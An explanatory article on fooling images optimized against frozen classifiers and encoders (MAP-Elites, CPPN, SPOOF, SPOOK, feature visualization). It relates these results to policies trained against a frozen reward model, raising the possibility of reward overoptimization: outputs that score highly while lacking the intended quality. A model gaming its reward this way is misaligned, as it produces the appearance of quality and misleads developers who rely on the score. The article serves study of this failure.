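# Fooling images optimized against fixed image classifiers, and what they imply for policies trained against a frozen reward model

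## Optimizing an input instead of a network

A fooling image is a picture that people cannot recognize but that an image classifier assigns to a familiar category with near certainty. To make one, researchers keep a trained classifier fixed and adjust the pixels of an input until the classifier's score for a chosen category, such as "lion", is as high as they can get it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune named these pictures in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014).

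Chatbot training has a similar setup. Developers train one network, the reward model, on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They then train a second network, the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model stays fixed during this second stage, the policy's answers are optimized against it roughly as the pixels are optimized against the classifier. How closely the two cases match depends on the details of both procedures, and the image case is the simpler one to start with.

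### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier is a function that takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns one number for each category. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608. The classifier computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a typical network of the period, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. On photographs kept out of training, the network's first choice was wrong 39.7% of the time, and its top five choices did not include the right answer 17.7% of the time.

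The raw outputs are the logits. Write $x$ for the image and $f_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and one can think of it as the evidence for its class. To get probabilities, the network passes the logits through a function called softmax:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The values of $p$ are positive, and they add up to one because the sum runs over all the classes. The classifier's confidence in class $c$ is $p_c(x)$.

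If a network with three classes gives a picture logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for car, softmax turns these into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If another picture gets 0 for cat and −6 for each of the others, the evidence for cat is weaker, but the confidence in cat rises to 99.5% because it depends only on the differences between the logits. Softmax also has no way to abstain, since the probabilities add up to one for any input, even a screen of static. Unless the designers have added a class for "none of these", all of that probability goes to the familiar categories.

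### Turning the optimization around

Training a classifier optimizes its weights. The labelled photographs stay fixed while the weights change in small steps to lower a loss, usually the average of $-\log p_y(x)$ over the training images, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label $y$ for image $x$. Each step requires the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing these slopes, finds them all in one backward pass through the network.

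The sweep can just as well continue down to the pixels. In 2009 Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent, at the University of Montreal, used this to find inputs that drive a chosen unit of a network as high as possible, a procedure that now goes by the name of activation maximization. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the output classes of their ImageNet classifier. The weights keep the values that training gave them, and the image changes instead. In its general form the problem is

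$$\max_x \; f_c(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, with every pixel free to vary, and $f_c(x)$ is the logit of the class the researcher picked. The regularizer $R(x)$ grows as the image departs from some standard of acceptability, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. Simonyan and colleagues use the sum of the squared pixel values as $R(x)$, which discourages extreme values. When $\lambda$ is zero, the objective is the logit alone. A regularizer that pulls the result towards the look of natural images is called an image prior, and its strength greatly affects the result. The formula is not specific to photographs. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) applies the same objective to networks trained on brain scans.

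The optimizer can maximize either the logit or the confidence $p_c$. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because an optimizer can raise $p_c$ merely by pushing the other classes down, as with the second cat picture above. When they tried $p_c$, the images were less distinct. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), also got better pictures from logits but were less sure why, since it may simply be harder to optimize through the softmax function. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, keep to Simonyan's explanation. The logit is the better target for picturing what a network has learned about a class, but finding out how confident a network can become about nonsense requires looking at $p_c$.

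The optimizer, for its part, may or may not have access to the weights. With access, it can use gradient ascent:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl(f_c(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr)$$

The derivative has one entry for each number in the image, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. For the 256 by 256 picture, a single backward pass computes all 196,608 entries. The search starts from random noise or a blank image and moves uphill. It is guaranteed to find only a local maximum, so different starting points may well lead to different images.

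Someone who can only submit images and read their scores has to use black-box search. The simplest version changes a few pixels at random, submits the result, keeps the change if the score went up, and repeats. Evolutionary algorithms do much the same with a population of images. Each query returns one number, where the gradient would have given 196,608, so the search generally needs far more queries. But it works on any system that returns a score, including one whose inner workings are secret. Whether the search uses gradients or only scores, the classifier is frozen, so nothing the optimizer finds leads to a correction.

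### Fooling images and adversarial examples

If the pixels of a photograph are changed in carefully chosen ways too small for the eye to notice, a classifier that labeled the original correctly may mislabel the result, which is called an adversarial example. In a case from 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues, a lion is relabeled "library". Nguyen and colleagues contrast this case with their own finding, typified by a fooling image of white-noise static that a classifier labels "lion" with near certainty.

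Adversarial examples and fooling images are easy to confuse because the same gradient can produce both. An adversarial example starts from a real image $x_0$ and stays within a small distance of it, so that $\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \varepsilon$ for some tiny $\varepsilon$. A fooling image has no such limit, so $x$ can end up anywhere in image space. The kind of mistake also differs. With an adversarial example, the classifier misses a correct label that anybody can see. When a fooling image looks like static, none of the 1,000 classes is correct, and the mistake is giving one of them nearly all the probability. Adversarial examples therefore test a network's behaviour close to its data, while fooling images typically test it off-distribution, on inputs unlike anything in the training set.

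*Feature Visualization* also applies the term "adversarial examples" to the noisy images that unconstrained optimization produces. The narrower sense, which covers only images kept close to an original, is more useful for thinking about policies because it distinguishes those images from the outputs of a policy in training, which doesn't have to stay close to any particular response.

### Reward models, policies and the KL penalty

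A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the text with that token added at the end as the new situation. This mapping does not supply a reward. A program that learns chess can take its reward from the rules of the game, but no rule gives a score for how helpful an answer is.

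The usual remedy is to learn the reward from people. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, and marks one as better. Call the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$. The reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$ is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and $\phi$ stands for its weights. To connect such numbers with choices, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

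$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x, y^+) - r_\phi(x, y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training then lowers the average over all the comparisons of the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x, y^+) - r_\phi(x, y^-)\bigr)$$

If both responses get the same score, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The loss falls to 0.127 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.127 if it scores 2 points lower.

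The Bradley-Terry probability is a softmax over two scores, so it too depends only on the difference between them. Adding 100 to every reward changes no probability. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. The comparisons can also be flawed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. A model that fits their choices will tend to fit these habits too. Its score is therefore a proxy reward, distinct from the true reward, which is the quality that the developers wanted to measure.

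A reward model also doesn't have to fit its training data closely to be used. *OR Else* (2026) trained a small reward model on 8,000 comparisons. Even on this training data, the model ranked the two responses correctly only 60 to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It was then frozen and used as the target in every policy run.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the loop that comes next. The policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a language model that can already follow instructions, generates a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, the optimizer adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$, and the cycle begins again with new prompts, often for thousands of batches. In its simplest form the adjustment is

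$$\Delta\theta \propto \bigl(r_\phi(x, y) - b\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make response $y$ more probable. The baseline $b$ can be the batch's average reward, so that responses with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.

The formula contains a derivative of the policy but none of the reward model, which supplies only a number. With respect to the reward model, this is therefore black-box search. It is an unusual kind because the optimizer edits the network that writes the responses instead of editing the responses directly, so what the network learns on one prompt can carry over to prompts it was not trained on.

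Most implementations do not maximize the reward alone. They subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\bigl(r_\phi(x, y)\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the same responses, so the penalty is largest when the policy often produces text that the starting model would almost never have produced. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimization, in which further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls.

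How much restraint this amounts to depends on $\beta$. Lambert derives the policy that solves the problem exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta$ at 1, a response that scores one point above another gains a factor of about 2.7 over it, relative to where the two started. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. A weak penalty thus leaves the highest-scoring responses in command even if the starting model rarely wrote them, although a response to which the starting model gave no probability at all stays out of reach.

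This objective resembles $f_c(x) - \lambda R(x)$. Each subtracts a penalty from a learned score, and the penalty grows as the image becomes less like natural images or as the policy's text becomes less like the starting model's. Neither penalty measures what people care about, which is whether the picture shows a lion or whether the answer is good.

A reward model can keep learning from new comparisons while a policy trains against it, as in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues that did much to establish the method. Freezing the reward model makes the setup comparable to fooling images, and the parts correspond as follows.

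| Fooling an image classifier | Training a policy |
|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | Frozen reward model |
| Image | Response to a prompt |
| Confidence in the chosen class | Reward |
| Search over pixels | Training of the policy's weights |

The third row is the loosest fit because confidence stops at 100%, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward has no built-in ceiling and behaves more like a logit. The question is whether a policy optimized hard against a frozen reward model will also produce the equivalent of static labelled "lion", which would be responses that score very well but have none of the quality the scores were meant to measure.

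## Searches for images that fool a fixed classifier

Nguyen and colleagues posted the founding experiment on fooling images in December 2014 and presented it in 2015 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They write that they had hoped to get recognizable pictures, and they had some reason to. Visitors to the website Picbreeder breed pictures by picking the ones they like as parents of the next generation, and they had made images that an ImageNet classifier often labelled much as they did. The new experiment replaced the visitors with the classifier, so an image survived if the classifier labelled it with high confidence, whatever it looked like to a person.

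The researchers ran their searches against two trained networks with fixed weights. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its top prediction is wrong 42.6% of the time. LeNet, a much smaller network, classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. It misclassifies 0.94% of new digits.

### Breeding images for every class at once

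The main search algorithm was MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe its general form. An engineer who wants fast robots might divide all possible robots into cells by height and weight. The algorithm then looks for the fastest robot in each cell, keeping the best one found so far and discarding the rest. For fooling images the cells are the classes, so the ImageNet archive has 1,000 places, and each holds the image with the highest confidence yet seen for its class. The search goes like this:

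1. Fill the archive from a batch of random images.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random, copy it, and make random changes to the copy.
3. Run the copy through the classifier, which returns a confidence for every class.
4. For each class where the copy beats the image now in the archive, put the copy in its place.
5. Go back to step 2.

A copy can replace the best image for any class in which it scores higher, including several classes at once. For example, an image bred from the best "baseball" might score higher as a "strawberry" than any image so far, and the search for strawberries then continues from it. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching. It can help because a search that accepts only improvements for a single class may get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the score, and the best image for another class may offer a way past it. MAP-Elites saved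 Nguyen and colleagues computing time, but the fooling does not depend on it, since they got the same results when they evolved images for one class at a time.

Drawing images at random and keeping the best would have worked much less well. Mouret and Clune point out that the chance of finding the highest-scoring point this way usually shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, and an ImageNet image has nearly 200,000 dimensions.

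### Static, patterns and gradient ascent

The effect of a random change to an image depends on how the image is encoded. Nguyen and colleagues tried two encodings. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately, as one number for MNIST and three (hue, saturation and brightness) for ImageNet. Every number starts at a random value. At first, each has a 10% chance of changing when the algorithm copies an image, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. Because neighbouring pixels change independently, the images look like television static throughout the search.

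The other encoding stores a picture as a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network or CPPN, that takes the coordinates $(x, y)$ of each pixel and returns its colour. Each node computes a simple function such as a sine or a Gaussian. A Gaussian has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so a node that applies it to the horizontal coordinate gives the picture left-right symmetry, while a sine gives repetition. The search mutates the network instead of the pixels, altering weights and connections and gradually adding nodes. One mutation can therefore change the entire picture, and the results are full of stripes, grids and smooth shading. The encoding works as a loose image prior that favours regular pictures, but not pictures of real things in particular.

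The researchers' third method used the network's weights to perform gradient ascent on the image. It followed Simonyan and colleagues, except that it maximized the confidence $p_c$ instead of the logit. Each search started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and continued until the confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were also mostly unrecognizable, but they looked unlike either kind of evolved image. Adding regularizers made them easier to recognize and slightly lowered the confidence.

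### Near certainty about unrecognizable images

With the direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPN images reached the same confidence within a few generations. They contained more strokes but still did not look like digits. Some patterns recurred across runs. Images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

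Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set was small. The direct encoding did do much worse against AlexNet, which had trained on 1.3 million photographs. Its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations. Even so, for 45 classes the search produced static that AlexNet assigned to the class with at least 99% confidence. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

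For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real photographs it had not trained on, and 86.7% on the ones it labelled correctly. A typical CPPN image thus scored about as high as a correctly labelled photograph, so filtering AlexNet's answers by confidence would not separate the two.

The researchers judged by eye that a person would not recognize the pictures without being told the class, but someone who is told can often see the connection. The "starfish" is orange against a watery blue, the "baseball" is white with red stitches, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. The search rewards whatever separates a class from the other 999, and red stitching on white does that even without a ball. The researchers' leading explanation is roughly that the network learns the boundaries between classes but not what the members of a class look like as a whole.

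Many of the CPPN images repeat one element many times. To test whether the repetition was only a product of the encoding, the researchers removed some of the copies by hand and ran the images through AlexNet again. In many cases the confidence dropped slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. This suggests that the network's confidence depends mostly on how many local features are present and little on how they fit together. An optimizer that maximizes confidence will therefore tend to keep adding fox ears, even though a photograph with a dozen pairs would be very unusual.

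AlexNet was hardest to fool on cats and dogs, which take up about 130 neighbouring classes in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network was trained on more pictures of cats and dogs than of most other things, so it may have learned them better, in which case larger datasets would make fooling harder. Alternatively, softmax may make high confidence in a single breed harder to reach. A picture with the features of a Japanese spaniel is likely to raise the logit for a Blenheim spaniel as well, and then neither breed can get close to 100%. Adding up the confidence over all the breeds would help to decide between the two explanations, since a picture that the network confidently classifies as a dog has fooled it even if the confidence is spread over several breeds. The published figures are for single classes, so the question remains open.

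### Other networks and ensembles

A fooling image might exploit accidents of one training run. To test this, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* compares two AlexNets that differ only in their random starting weights, giving each the CPPN images evolved for the other. Both networks gave the same first label to 64.4% of the images, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1% of the images, and when their labels agreed, the network used to evolve the image was nearly always more confident.

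The overlap was smaller for networks with different architectures. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a deeper and more accurate classifier, to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Some of what the search exploits is therefore shared by networks trained on the same photographs, but most of it is specific to the network the images were evolved for.

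Fooling images are not always specific to one network, so averaging several networks is only a partial defence. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search on the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The ensemble made the search harder, but after 4,000 generations it had still found images for 231 of the 1,000 classes with an average confidence of 90% or more. For the average to reach 90%, each network must give the class at least 70%, since the other two can give it at most 100%. The median over all the classes was 65.2%, which is harder to interpret because two fooled networks could produce it even if the third gave the class no probability at all.

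### One pixel at a time

The classifier may be responding to real features of the class in an odd setting, such as the colours of a starfish or the stitching of a baseball. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, observed that existing fooling images keep some characteristic features of their targets, visible on close inspection. They asked whether an image with no such features could also fool a network. Their method, which altered a few pixels in an image of a single colour, worked on small datasets but failed on ImageNet.

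*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) fooled classifiers at ImageNet scale with nearly blank images, using an even simpler search with no population or archive. The search starts from a black image of 224 by 224 pixels. At each step, the program sets one randomly chosen colour channel of one random pixel to a random value and runs the image through the classifier. It keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises and undoes it otherwise. With 50,000 queries per class, the program can try changing at most a third of the image's 150,528 values.

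Gupta and colleagues also reran both evolutionary searches from 2014 on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a later convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels). They ran each search with its original budget and with an extended one of 50,000 queries per class. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes, with the share of classes fooled in brackets.

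| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original | 2,000 | 90.8% (93.4%) | 51.6% (87.0%) | 79.5% (93.9%) |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.2% (98.7%) | 81.8% (97.1%) | 92.4% (99.7%) |
| Direct, original | 8,000 | 25.9% (65.4%) | 28.7% (81.3%) | 95.1% (100%) |
| Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.9% (99.1%) | 79.5% (96.4%) | 99.5% (100%) |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% (89.1%) | 98.0% (96.0%) | 99.6% (100%) |

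The medians are more informative than the shares in brackets, because a high share does not imply near certainty. The original CPPN search fooled ResNet-50 on 87% of classes, but with a median confidence of only 52%.

The rerun on AlexNet roughly replicated the 2014 results, with 90.8% against 88.11% for CPPN images and 25.9% against 21.59% for directly encoded images, which look like static. With about six times as many queries, the figure for static on the same network rose from 25.9% to 99.9%. Most of the protection against static that a large training set seemed to provide in 2014 was therefore the result of stopping the search too early. A search that fails to find a fooling image may only have needed more queries.

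SPOOF's images are the sparsest. The program changed 2.35% of the pixels for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16, leaving coloured dots scattered on a black canvas. It is hard to find a starfish's colours or a baseball's stitching in these images, so the milder reading does not cover them. All 1,000 classes took between 12 minutes and 1.7 hours on one modern graphics processor, while the extended CPPN runs took more than three days. SPOOF's mean confidence was 75.4% on AlexNet and 79.5% on ResNet-50, well below the medians, so a minority of classes on each network still had low confidence when the search budget ran out.

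ViT-B/16 had no such holdouts, with a mean of 99.4%. It was the easiest of the three to fool in every comparison except the CPPN search, where AlexNet was about as vulnerable. SPOOF brought it to a median of 95% after 13,700 queries, and static evolved with the original budget reached 95.1% on it, compared with less than 30% on the other two. The newer and more accurate design was thus no safer, and it was much more vulnerable to static. It is less clear whether transformers in general share this weakness, because Gupta and colleagues tested only one, and its training may matter as much as its architecture.

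### From classifiers to image encoders

Many current vision systems compare vectors instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. They use an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and training moves the vector of an image towards the vector of its caption. The score for a match is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which could in principle reach 1 but is usually about 0.3 for a good match.

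Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, showed that one image can fool CLIP for many texts at once. They optimized an image to match the titles of ten famous paintings, always raising the score of the lowest-scoring title. The final image had a CLIP score of about 0.54 for every title, while the actual paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. An image optimized with a black-box version of the method for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 97.9% of the real photographs of those classes. Two later models of the same type, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

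Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, applied the one-pixel search to encoders. They tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, a 2025 encoder from Meta trained only on images. The search starts from a white canvas and keeps each change that raises the cosine similarity between the image's vector and a target vector. For OpenCLIP, the target is either the vector of a prompt naming an ImageNet class or the average vector of the captions for a photograph in the Flickr30k collection. For DINOv3, it is the average vector of 50 photographs from a class. The search succeeds if the finished image's vector is closer to its target than to the other 999 targets in the set.

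| Encoder and targets | Target ranked first | Target in top five | Values edited | Ranked first with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet prompts | 94.1% | 98.5% | 0.29% | 0.1% |
| OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | 87.6% | 95.8% | 0.28% | 0.1% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet averages | 85.8% | 94.9% | 0.61% | 0.1% |

An edit of 0.29% changes fewer than 450 of the 150,528 values. The last column is a control that tests whether any dots on white would confuse the encoder. For each target, the researchers changed the same number of values as the search had, but chose the places and new values at random. The target then ranked first one time in a thousand, which is exactly chance, so the search's success depended entirely on its choice of dots.

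Softmax confidence can be high even when there is little evidence for the class. Cosine similarity does not have this problem, yet on OpenCLIP the dotted canvases averaged 0.331 for ImageNet prompts, while real photographs of the right class averaged 0.267. On DINOv3, the photographs had the higher mean but the canvases had the higher median. A reward model also outputs a raw score, so these encoder results are a closer parallel to it than the softmax results are.

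Gupta and colleagues also asked whether a dotted canvas might be a faint version of a photograph. They blended each canvas step by step into a real photograph of the target and measured the similarity at each step. If the two images shared the same features, the score should have stayed high throughout. Instead, it usually fell sharply at the start and recovered only near the photograph. The researchers conclude that dots and photographs reach the target in different ways. The drop is evidence against a hidden likeness, but it would also be expected from any very fragile pattern, and these patterns are fragile. In a check on 64 of the targets, ordinary JPEG compression cut the first-place rate for OpenCLIP on ImageNet from 93.8% to 14.1%, and trimming the edges of the image cut it to 4.7%.

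The dot images rarely transfer to other networks either. Canvases made for OpenCLIP got the intended class ranked first 0.6% of the time on DINOv3, and 1.1% of the time on a second OpenCLIP model that differs mainly in patch size. The CPPN images of 2014 transferred across architectures much more often, 17 to 21% of the time. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap would make sense if patterned images contain features that many networks learn, while isolated dots exploit the quirks of one network. Poor transfer doesn't matter when optimizing against a single frozen network, because an input only has to work on the network that scores it.

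### How much depends on the search

All of these image experiments rely on someone's judgement that a picture does not show a lion or a starfish. Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, studied a case that needs no such judgement. They used Avida, a simulated world in which short computer programs copy themselves and evolve. A program of nine instructions, each chosen from 26, can take about 5.43 trillion forms. An earlier exhaustive search tested them all and found that exactly 36,171 can replicate, or about one in 150 million.

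Gupta and Adami trained a small network to tell replicators from other programs, and it was right 99.97% of the time on a balanced test set. They then froze the network and ran a hill climb that changed one instruction at a time, keeping each change that raised the network's confidence in "replicator". Within 150 queries, all 1,560 runs reached essentially 100% confidence, but none found a replicator. The typical run ended three or four instructions away from the nearest real one, so the network had learned roughly what replicators look like but not the exact combinations of instructions that make them work.

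The test results show why this was likely. The network wrongly accepted 2 of the 3,618 non-replicators in the test set. Two errors are too few for a precise rate, but at that rate the network would wrongly accept about 3 billion of the 5.43 trillion programs, of which only 36,171 are true replicators. Its accuracy looked nearly perfect because replicators made up half of the test set, though they are extremely rare among all programs.

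Because the truth is known for every program, the experiment also cleanly measures how much the search procedure matters. Gupta and Adami kept the same frozen network, changed only the search, and gave each search about 300 queries. Each run started from random programs, and the figures average the highest confidence reached in each run.

| Search | Confidence reached |
|---|---|
| Greedy hill climb | 100% |
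| Evolution, keeping the top fifth | 99.3% |
| Evolution, by tournaments | 87.3% |
| Hill climb that sometimes accepts a worse program | 43.1% |
| Random walk | 19.3% |

None of these searches found a replicator, and stronger selection for the score only raised the network's confidence in programs that do not work. When the classifier was instead a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the greedy climb reached a lower confidence (74.5%) but ended on a true replicator in 26% of runs. Optimizing against a frozen score can therefore find a true solution, even when true solutions are this rare.

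The starting image can determine whether a search succeeds. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the white canvas with a black one, the first-place rate for ImageNet prompts on OpenCLIP fell from 94.1% to 35.3%. With a canvas of random noise it was 0.1%, no better than chance. In the SPOOF experiments, by contrast, black worked best, and ViT-B/16 remained easy to fool even from noise. The inputs that fool a given network may be the same in every run, but whether a search reaches them within its budget depends on where it starts and which steps it can take.

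This limits what we can conclude about policies from pixel searches. The searches show that frozen networks give very high scores to inputs with none of the quality being scored, and that a search without access to the weights can find such inputs within a few hours. They don't show how likely an optimizer under other constraints is to find them. A policy in training starts from fluent text instead of a blank image, its updates change the answers to many prompts together, and a KL penalty usually holds it close to its starting model. Any of these could keep the policy from reaching meaningless text that scores highly, or could only delay it, as the small query budget used in 2014 delayed the discovery of static that fooled AlexNet.

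## Feature visualization with and without constraints

An image optimized only to raise a network's score need not be recognizable. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned need images that people can interpret, so since 2009 they have added successive constraints to activation maximization. This practice is called feature visualization. Like the fooling experiments, it optimizes images for a high activation or score on the same frozen networks, so its history shows what is needed to produce something other than static.

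### Why plain gradient ascent gives noise

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the Fourier transform calculates how strong each one is. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, like the shading of a sky, while the highest-frequency waves flip between light and dark from one pixel to the next. In photographs, the power of a wave with frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$. A wave that repeats 100 times across the picture typically has about a ten-thousandth of the power of one that repeats once.

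Plain gradient ascent on pixels produces images full of high-frequency noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size does not prevent this. A long run tends to bring out some of what a unit detects, but the noise still dominates the image.

Some of the noise comes from the network's architecture. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and many of its layers move the filter two pixels at a time to save computation. If the filter is three pixels wide, every other pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the pixels in between fall under only one. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all positions, so some pixels get a larger gradient than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the picture. In two dimensions, each pixel falls under 4, 2 or 1 positions, in a checkerboard pattern, and each further layer of this kind adds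 its own pattern.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation by visualizing units of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without the paper's full set of constraints, early layers, where the gradient passes through few convolutions, gave clear pictures, while deeper layers gave noise. Architecture is probably not the only cause, though. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that networks also make real use of fine detail that people ignore, in which case adding such detail is a legitimate way to raise the score.

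### Limits on size and roughness

The earliest constraint dealt only with the overall size of the input. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation of one unit and $\rho$ is the average length of a training image, treated as a vector. Some limit is necessary. The activation of a unit in the first layer is $w \cdot x + b$, which grows forever as $x$ gets longer, but with the length fixed the best input is simply a scaled copy of the unit's weights $w$. For units in higher layers there is no such formula. The researchers started from random pixels, took a gradient step, rescaled the image to length $\rho$, and repeated until the activation stopped rising.

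"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" tested optimization with only a limit on the image's norm, using networks with three hidden layers trained on handwritten digits or 12 by 12 patches of photographs. For a given unit, nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern, which activated that unit much more than other units. The third-layer patterns looked complex but interpretable. The norm limit may have been enough because these networks had no convolutional filters, or because the images were tiny.

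In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used a softer version of the same limit on ImageNet classes, the penalty $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$. They started from a blank image and added the average training image to the result. The pictures show several aspects of an object jumbled together. The penalty depends only on the sum of squared pixel values, so it is the same for a faint checkerboard and a smooth gradient with equal sums.

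To discourage noise in particular, a penalty has to compare neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced one in 2015, called total variation:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \lvert x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j} \rvert + \lvert x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j} \rvert$$

In a row of 224 pixels, a single edge from 0 to 1 adds 1 to this sum, while pixels that alternate between 0 and 1 add 223. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect, because it amounts to penalizing the squared size of each frequency component, with a heavier penalty at higher frequencies. Both methods also weaken real edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several more regularizers that together gave clearer pictures.

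Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka brought the technique to a wide public with *Inceptionism* (June 2015). To picture a banana, they started from random noise and optimized it towards the class "banana". This did not work very well until they required the image to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Their pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, and they suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

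The version known as DeepDream starts from a photograph and maximizes the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer, $\sum_i a_i(x)^2$, rather than the score of a chosen class. The slope of $a^2$ is $2a$, so the features that are already strongest grow fastest. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird becomes more like one with every step until a detailed bird appears. The network in this example had trained mostly on images of animals, so the clouds turned into animals. Maximizing lower layers produced strokes and ornaments instead. The researchers judged all of these results by eye, as was usual in the field.

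### Changing the route through image space

By 2017 the field had a large stock of tricks, which *Feature Visualization* sorted and combined on GoogLeNet. One of them is to require a high score under small random changes to the image:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \, f(\tau(x))$$

Here $\tau$ is a random transformation, redrawn at each of 2,560 steps. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Shifting a checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its negative, so gradients that strengthen the pattern in one position weaken it in the next and largely cancel. The same shift barely changes an eye or a wing. The dotted canvases that fooled OpenCLIP would do badly under this objective, since just trimming their edges removed most of their success.

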